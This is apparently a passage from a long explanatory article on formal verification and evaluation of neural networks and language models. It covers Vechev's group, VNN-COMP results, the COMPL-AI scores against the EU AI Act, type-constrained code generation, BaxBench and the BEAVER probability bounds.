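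Vechev's group built DeepT, a verifier for transformers, which Bonaert, Dimitrov, Baader and Vechev described in *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* (2021). It extends zonotopes to changes measured by ℓ1 or ℓ2 distance and adds rules for products and softmax. On networks of up to 12 layers that classified text as positive or negative, DeepT certified average distances up to 28 times larger than the best earlier method could. It also certified some long sentences against every combination of synonyms, where checking each combination would have taken 100 to 1,000 times longer. These networks were small classifiers that did not generate text, although *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Large Language Models* (2023) presents DeepT as a method for "large transformers".

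The 2026 contest includes a benchmark of two transformers that classify images, which are also tiny. They have two or three layers and 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, and classify about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. The team behind α,β-CROWN, which proposed the benchmark, removed images that a simple method could certify and most of those with known adversarial examples, then asked for proofs at ε = 1/255. With 100 seconds per image, α,β-CROWN proved 123 of the 200 cases. A tool called ACT reported proofs for all 200, but this is weak evidence because the benchmark has almost no known adversarial examples that could expose a false proof. ACT also gave ten wrong or unsupported answers elsewhere in the contest.

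The contest's largest network is VGG-16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. ERAN's figures count neurons, of which VGG-16 has about 13.6 million, some 14 times as many as the ResNet-34 of 2019. α,β-CROWN proved all 18 properties specified for VGG-16. Some of these let only one pixel vary and others let every pixel vary, so proving all 18 does not amount to a certified accuracy of 100%. VGG-16 was already the largest network in the previous year's contest, which Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

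The number of parameters alone is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify. Five tools solved every problem in a benchmark whose networks have up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs. With so few inputs, a verifier can cut the input region into small pieces instead of splitting ReLUs.

Writing a verifier, at least, now takes much less work. Two researchers at Stony Brook University created Vibecheck in two months with the AI coding tool Claude Code, and it came second overall, close behind α,β-CROWN.

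Language models are far larger than any network in the contest. Kimi K2, an open-weight model that Moonshot released in 2025, has about a trillion parameters, more than 7,000 times as many as VGG-16. The contest's safeNLP benchmark involves text, but the verifier examines only a classifier with about 4,000 parameters. A language model first turns each sentence into a list of 30 numbers for the classifier to read, and the proof does not cover that language model.

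*Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise finds that abstract interpretation and exact solvers so far apply only to small networks. It predicts that proofs of individual properties will become feasible for models with billions of parameters. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) instead bounds the probability of unsafe output.

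## What do Vechev and his colleagues use where proof is out of reach?

For models that are too large to certify, Vechev and his colleagues mostly run the model on fixed sets of test questions and score its answers. Some of their work on generated code still gives formal guarantees, but these cover the model's output, not the network. Vechev does not appear to have publicly explained why his group took up language models. The size limits of certification are probably one reason. Another may be that nobody has written a formal specification for most of what people want from a chatbot.

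### LatticeFlow and the ETH course

Vechev began working on measurement before he worked on language models. In mid-2020 he founded LatticeFlow AI with Andreas Krause, another ETH professor, and the computer scientists Petar Tsankov and Pavol Bielik. ETH Zurich (2021) announced that the company was developing a product to assess how robust and reliable a customer's AI models are and to suggest improvements. Swiss Federal Railways, the US Army and Germany's Federal Office for Information Security were already working with the company. ETH also mentioned that the group's verifier ERAN had won a certification contest the year before, but it did not promise customers proofs about their models.

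A robustness certificate cannot rule out one of the failures that the company set out to prevent. INSAIT's *A Bulgarian-founded company for a new generation of artificial intelligence* gives the example of models for diagnosing COVID-19 that did well on selected test data and then failed on other patients. A certificate covers only small changes to one patient's scan, and another patient's scan differs by more than that. Vechev's only comment in the article is about what the company's new office would do for Bulgaria.

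The group's teaching changed more gradually. In 2020 ETH Zurich listed eight topics for its course on reliable AI, including three on certification and provably robust training and none on language models. The 2023 course ended with one session on language models. By 2025, four of the 13 sessions were about language models, covering attacks, privacy, watermarks and evaluation. Four others still covered certification and randomized smoothing, including DeepPoly and branch and bound. LatticeFlow gave the final lecture.

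### From the AI Act to a score

In October 2024, ETH, INSAIT and LatticeFlow released COMPL-AI, which scores language models against the European Union's AI Act. In Sciena's *How law-abiding is AI?*, Vechev welcomes the Act but complains that its high-level requirements lack "a clear and precise technical interpretation", which in certification terms is a specification. He says this gap makes it hard both to develop compliant models and to assess whether existing ones comply.

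In *COMPL-AI Framework*, a paper with Vechev as last author, Guldimann, Spiridonov and colleagues (2024) try to turn the EU AI Act into requirements that can be tested. They start from six ethical principles in the Act, such as transparency and technical robustness. Under each principle they collect the Act's legal requirements, translate them into technical requirements for the model, and attach benchmarks where suitable ones exist. This gives 27 benchmarks covering 12 technical requirements. The principle of human oversight has no benchmarks because it concerns how people deploy a system.

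The requirement for robustness shows how the translation works:

- Article 15 of the Act demands "an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" from high-risk systems, such as those used in education or critical infrastructure. Article 55 demands adversarial testing of general-purpose models that pose systemic risks.
- The researchers turn this into a technical requirement called "robustness and predictability".
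- They attach five benchmarks. One repeats multiple-choice exam questions with spelling errors, dialect or paraphrases and measures how much the model's results suffer. Two make small edits to a text that change the right answer, to see whether the model notices. The other two check whether its answers are consistent with one another.
- Each benchmark gives a score between 0 and 1, and the average is the score for the requirement. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, got 0.90.

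Averaging GPT-4 Turbo's 0.77 for resilience to cyberattacks with its other scores for technical robustness and safety gives it 0.83 for that principle. Its average over the five principles that have benchmarks is 0.84, the highest of the 12 models. Guldimann and colleagues weight everything equally because the Act does not rank its requirements. The table shows five of the models, all now several generations old.

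| Model | Robustness | Cyberattack resilience | Disclosure of AI | Fairness | Harmful content | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 0.90 | 0.77 | 0.97 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.84 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 0.81 | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Llama 3-70B | 0.77 | 0.60 | 1.00 | 0.54 | 0.97 | 0.79 |
| Yi-34B | 0.77 | 0.56 | 0.36 | 0.62 | 0.96 | 0.75 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.53 | 0.27 | 0.99 | 0.51 | 0.98 | 0.72 |

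Large differences don't show up in the overall scores. Mistral-7B is only 0.12 behind GPT-4 Turbo overall, but it scored 0.27 on cyberattack resilience, which measures how well a model resists attempts to make it break its rules or reveal its instructions. All 12 models scored at least 0.96 on avoiding harmful content, but none scored above 0.63 on fairness.

Guldimann and colleagues conclude that none of the models fully complied with the Act. The scores alone cannot establish this, because there is no pass mark, and the researchers acknowledge that they cannot judge compliance from a score until official standards exist. Better evidence is that no developer had disclosed enough about its training process and data, and no model had the built-in watermark that the researchers consider necessary under Article 50 to make its text detectable as machine-written.

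### Requirements that COMPL-AI could not measure

The researchers found no usable test for two of the Act's requirements. Corrigibility, roughly how easily people can correct or reverse a system's results, has no agreed technical definition. There are no rigorous tools for explainability, and a language model's own explanation of its answer is often unreliable. The researchers wrote tests for the suitability of training data, but could not run them because they had no access to the data.

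Other tests ran but revealed little. The privacy benchmark checks whether a model has memorised particular people's details, such as email addresses. Without the training data, the researchers had to guess which details to look for, and every model got a perfect score. The copyright benchmark looks for passages from certain books and has the same weakness. Every model scored 0.98 or more on it.

These tests still affect the totals. Every model received nearly full marks for privacy and data governance, but zero for traceability because of the missing watermarks. Without that zero, GPT-4 Turbo's transparency score would be about 0.95 instead of 0.71.

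Even a clear result may not show whether a system complies with the law. Article 50 obliges providers to design systems so that people know they are dealing with an AI. COMPL-AI tests only the model, with 74 yes/no questions, some of them misleading, to which it must reply that it is not human. Yi-34B did so only 36% of the time. But the legal duty applies to the whole system, so a provider could presumably inform users with a notice on the screen, whatever the model replies.

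### Why a benchmark score is not a certificate

A certificate covers every input in a stated set, whereas passing an item in COMPL-AI shows only that a model gave one acceptable answer to one prompt. It doesn't prove that the model would answer a differently worded prompt acceptably. The model may even answer the same prompt differently next time, since language models usually generate text partly at random.

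A perfect score also leaves room for failures. Claude 3 Opus passed all 74 disclosure questions. If these were a random sample of the questions users ask, its failure rate could still be up to about 4%, at the usual 95% confidence level. But the researchers made the questions up, so the score does not support even that estimate for real conversations.

Certified accuracy is also an average over a sample, but each success counted in it has been proved. The advantage of benchmarks is that researchers can run them on a model of any size, including one they can access only through a company's interface. They can also test for toxicity or bias without defining either mathematically.

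Vechev has presented COMPL-AI as unfinished. In INSAIT's launch announcement (2024), he invites other researchers to refine its interpretation of the Act and add benchmarks, and suggests extending the method to other laws. The European Commission's spokesperson welcomed COMPL-AI as "a first step". In February 2025 LatticeFlow AI applied the framework, which still had 27 benchmarks, to models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and reported gaps in cybersecurity and bias.

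The Act's rules for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. Most duties for high-risk systems were due in August 2026, but according to Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026), the EU institutions agreed on 7 May 2026 to postpone the duties for uses listed in Annex III until December 2027. The agreement still needed formal adoption then.

### Guarantees for generated code

Programming languages have exact rules, which makes formal guarantees possible for some of what a language model writes. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (Mündler, He and colleagues, 2025, with Vechev as last author) describes a method that prevents a model from breaking a language's type rules. These rules stop a program from, say, using a number where it needs text. The paper calls ordinary code generation "a probabilistic process that does not provide any formal guarantees".

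A language model writes a program one token at a time, where a token is a short piece of text. The method checks each token before adding it:

- The model proposes a token according to its probabilities.
- A checker works out whether the program so far, with this token added, could still become a well-typed program.
- If it could, the token stays. If not, the checker sets the token's probability to zero and the model proposes another.
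- The model may stop only when the program is complete and well-typed.

The proof is by induction. The program begins as a valid prefix, each accepted token keeps it valid, and the model cannot stop early, so every finished program is well-typed.

The hard part is judging unfinished code, which an ordinary compiler does not do. Mündler and colleagues give an example in TypeScript, a widely used language for web software. The variable `num` holds a number, and the model CodeLlama 34B has just written `parseInt(num`. The model continued with `, 10)`, which is grammatical but wrong, because `parseInt` needs text as its first argument. The checker rejects this continuation. It searches a graph whose nodes are types and whose edges are operations that lead from one type to another, and it allows `.toString()` because that operation turns the number into text.

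Earlier methods enforced only grammar, but grammar errors made up just 6% of the compilation errors in the group's tests. The other 94% were type errors. Type constraints cut compilation errors by more than half on two standard sets of programming tasks, for models with 2 to 34 billion parameters. The share of programs that worked correctly rose by 3.5% to 5.5% in relative terms when models wrote new code or translated it from another language, and by an average of 37% when they repaired code that did not compile.

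Errors did not fall to zero, presumably because the guarantee covers only programs that the model finishes, and only the part of TypeScript that the checker supports. A well-typed program can also be incorrect. For example, a function that should test whether a text contains a whole number is well-typed even if it always returns true.

The proof covers only the checker and the rules of the language, not the network. Every finished program would be well-typed even if the model picked tokens at random. The method can therefore work with models far too large to certify.

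### Testing whether generated code is secure

Type rules do not exclude most security flaws, so Vechev's group returns to testing for these. BaxBench, a benchmark the group published in 2025, contains 392 tasks in which a language model has to write a complete backend, the part of a web application that runs on a server and handles users' requests. The researchers test whether each program works, then run attacks that security experts have written for that type of application.

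The best model at the time, OpenAI's o1, wrote working programs for 62% of the tasks. On average, the attacks succeeded against about half of each model's working programs. A successful attack proves that a program is insecure, but a program that withstands all the attacks may still have a flaw that the experts did not think of, so the true share of insecure programs could be higher.

Coding models have improved greatly since then, but a newer test suggests that security still lags. In April 2026, the best scores on the *AI Coding Agent Security Benchmark* (2026) from Endor Labs, which sells security products, were 84.9% for working code and 24% for secure code. The tasks differ from BaxBench's, so the figures do not show a trend.

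### Singh's case for formal methods

Gagandeep Singh, Vechev's former doctoral student and now an assistant professor at the University of Illinois Urbana-Champaign, thinks researchers have given up too soon on formal guarantees for large models. In his abstract for a May 2026 seminar, circulated by Lummis (2026) in *GSAI Seminar May 2026*, he describes benchmarking and red teaming, where people try to provoke bad behaviour, as "less rigorous alternatives". He calls formal verification a necessary foundation for trustworthy systems and asks for substantial investment in it.

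The following month, Singh (2026) said in a keynote, *Formal Methods for Frontier AI Systems*, that these methods can certify safety properties, guide a model's output with formal specifications, and help to train safer models and build agents that provably obey stated constraints. Vechev's group also guides output, using type rules, so Singh and the group differ mainly over whether one can certify the model's own behaviour.

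Singh's best evidence is *BEAVER*, which Suresh, Wadhwa and colleagues (2025) developed in his group. They concede that abstract interpretation and exact solvers would "either not scale to LLM-sized architectures or yield vacuous over-approximations". BEAVER instead takes probabilities from the model and computes, for one prompt, lower and upper bounds on the probability that the model's response satisfies a given constraint.

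The method builds a tree of possible responses. At each step it takes the most probable unfinished response, computes the model's probability for each possible next token, and discards any continuation that breaks the constraint. The lower bound is the total probability of the finished responses that satisfy the constraint. The upper bound adds the probability of the unfinished ones, since they might still satisfy it.

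Suresh and colleagues illustrate this with a toy model that writes computer commands and must not delete files, change permissions or open the password file. At the first step, forbidden commands have a total probability of 0.1, so the upper bound on the probability of a safe command falls from 1 to 0.9. After ten queries to the model, that probability is known to lie between 0.7 and 0.8. Drawing ten complete responses at random takes 34 queries and gives a wider range, from 0.448 to 0.93.

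They then tested four open-weight models with 4 to 70 billion parameters. On 100 mathematical problems, Llama 3.3 70B's average probability of answering correctly was between 43.5% and 45.4%. To test security, they had the models complete 204 pieces of code after a prompt designed to encourage insecure code. In 86 of the 204 cases, BEAVER proved that Qwen3-30B had more than a 10% chance of writing insecure code. Random sampling with the same number of queries could prove this in only two cases.

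These bounds hold with certainty, unlike the statistical guarantees of most earlier work on certifying language models, but they depend on several conditions:

- The constraint must be one that no continuation can repair once a response has broken it. A ban on certain words qualifies, and a demand that the response end with a correct summary does not.
- The verifier needs the model's exact probabilities for every token, which rules out outsiders checking a model that they can only query through a company's interface.
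- The bounds apply to one setting of how randomly the model picks its words. With a less random setting, the number of cases in which BEAVER proved a risk for Qwen3-4B rose from 68 to 110.
- A program has to decide what counts as a violation. In the security test this was a detector that looks for known insecure patterns, so a flaw that matched no pattern counted as safe.

The responses were also short, at most 32 tokens in the security test, or two to three lines of code.

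BEAVER's largest gap is that each result covers a single prompt. A local robustness certificate covers infinitely many inputs, each with one answer, while BEAVER covers one input and all its possible answers. If a user changes one word of the prompt, the bounds no longer apply. BEAVER makes the score on each benchmark question more reliable, but it doesn't show how the model will respond to questions outside the benchmark. Suresh and colleagues leave guarantees over many prompts to future work.

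### AI-written proofs about software

AI systems can now also write formal proofs about ordinary software. In *Full-stack verification is the new trend*, Fonseca describes how the company Harmonic used its AI agent Aristotle on a C library for arithmetic with very large numbers. The agent fixed bugs and proved that a faster version of the code was equivalent to the original. In *When AI Writes the Code, Who Proves It Works?* (2026), Lorica interviews Leo de Moura, who created Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check. They discuss how specifications become more important as AI writes more of the code.

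Such a proof concerns the program, not the AI that wrote it. The AI can be unreliable because a small, trusted checker verifies every step and will reject a faulty proof. But a correct proof of one program is no evidence that the same AI will write the next program correctly or behave safely in a conversation. As with type constraints, the guarantee is possible because it does not depend on what happens inside the network. Vechev does not appear to have commented publicly on these proofs or on Singh's argument.
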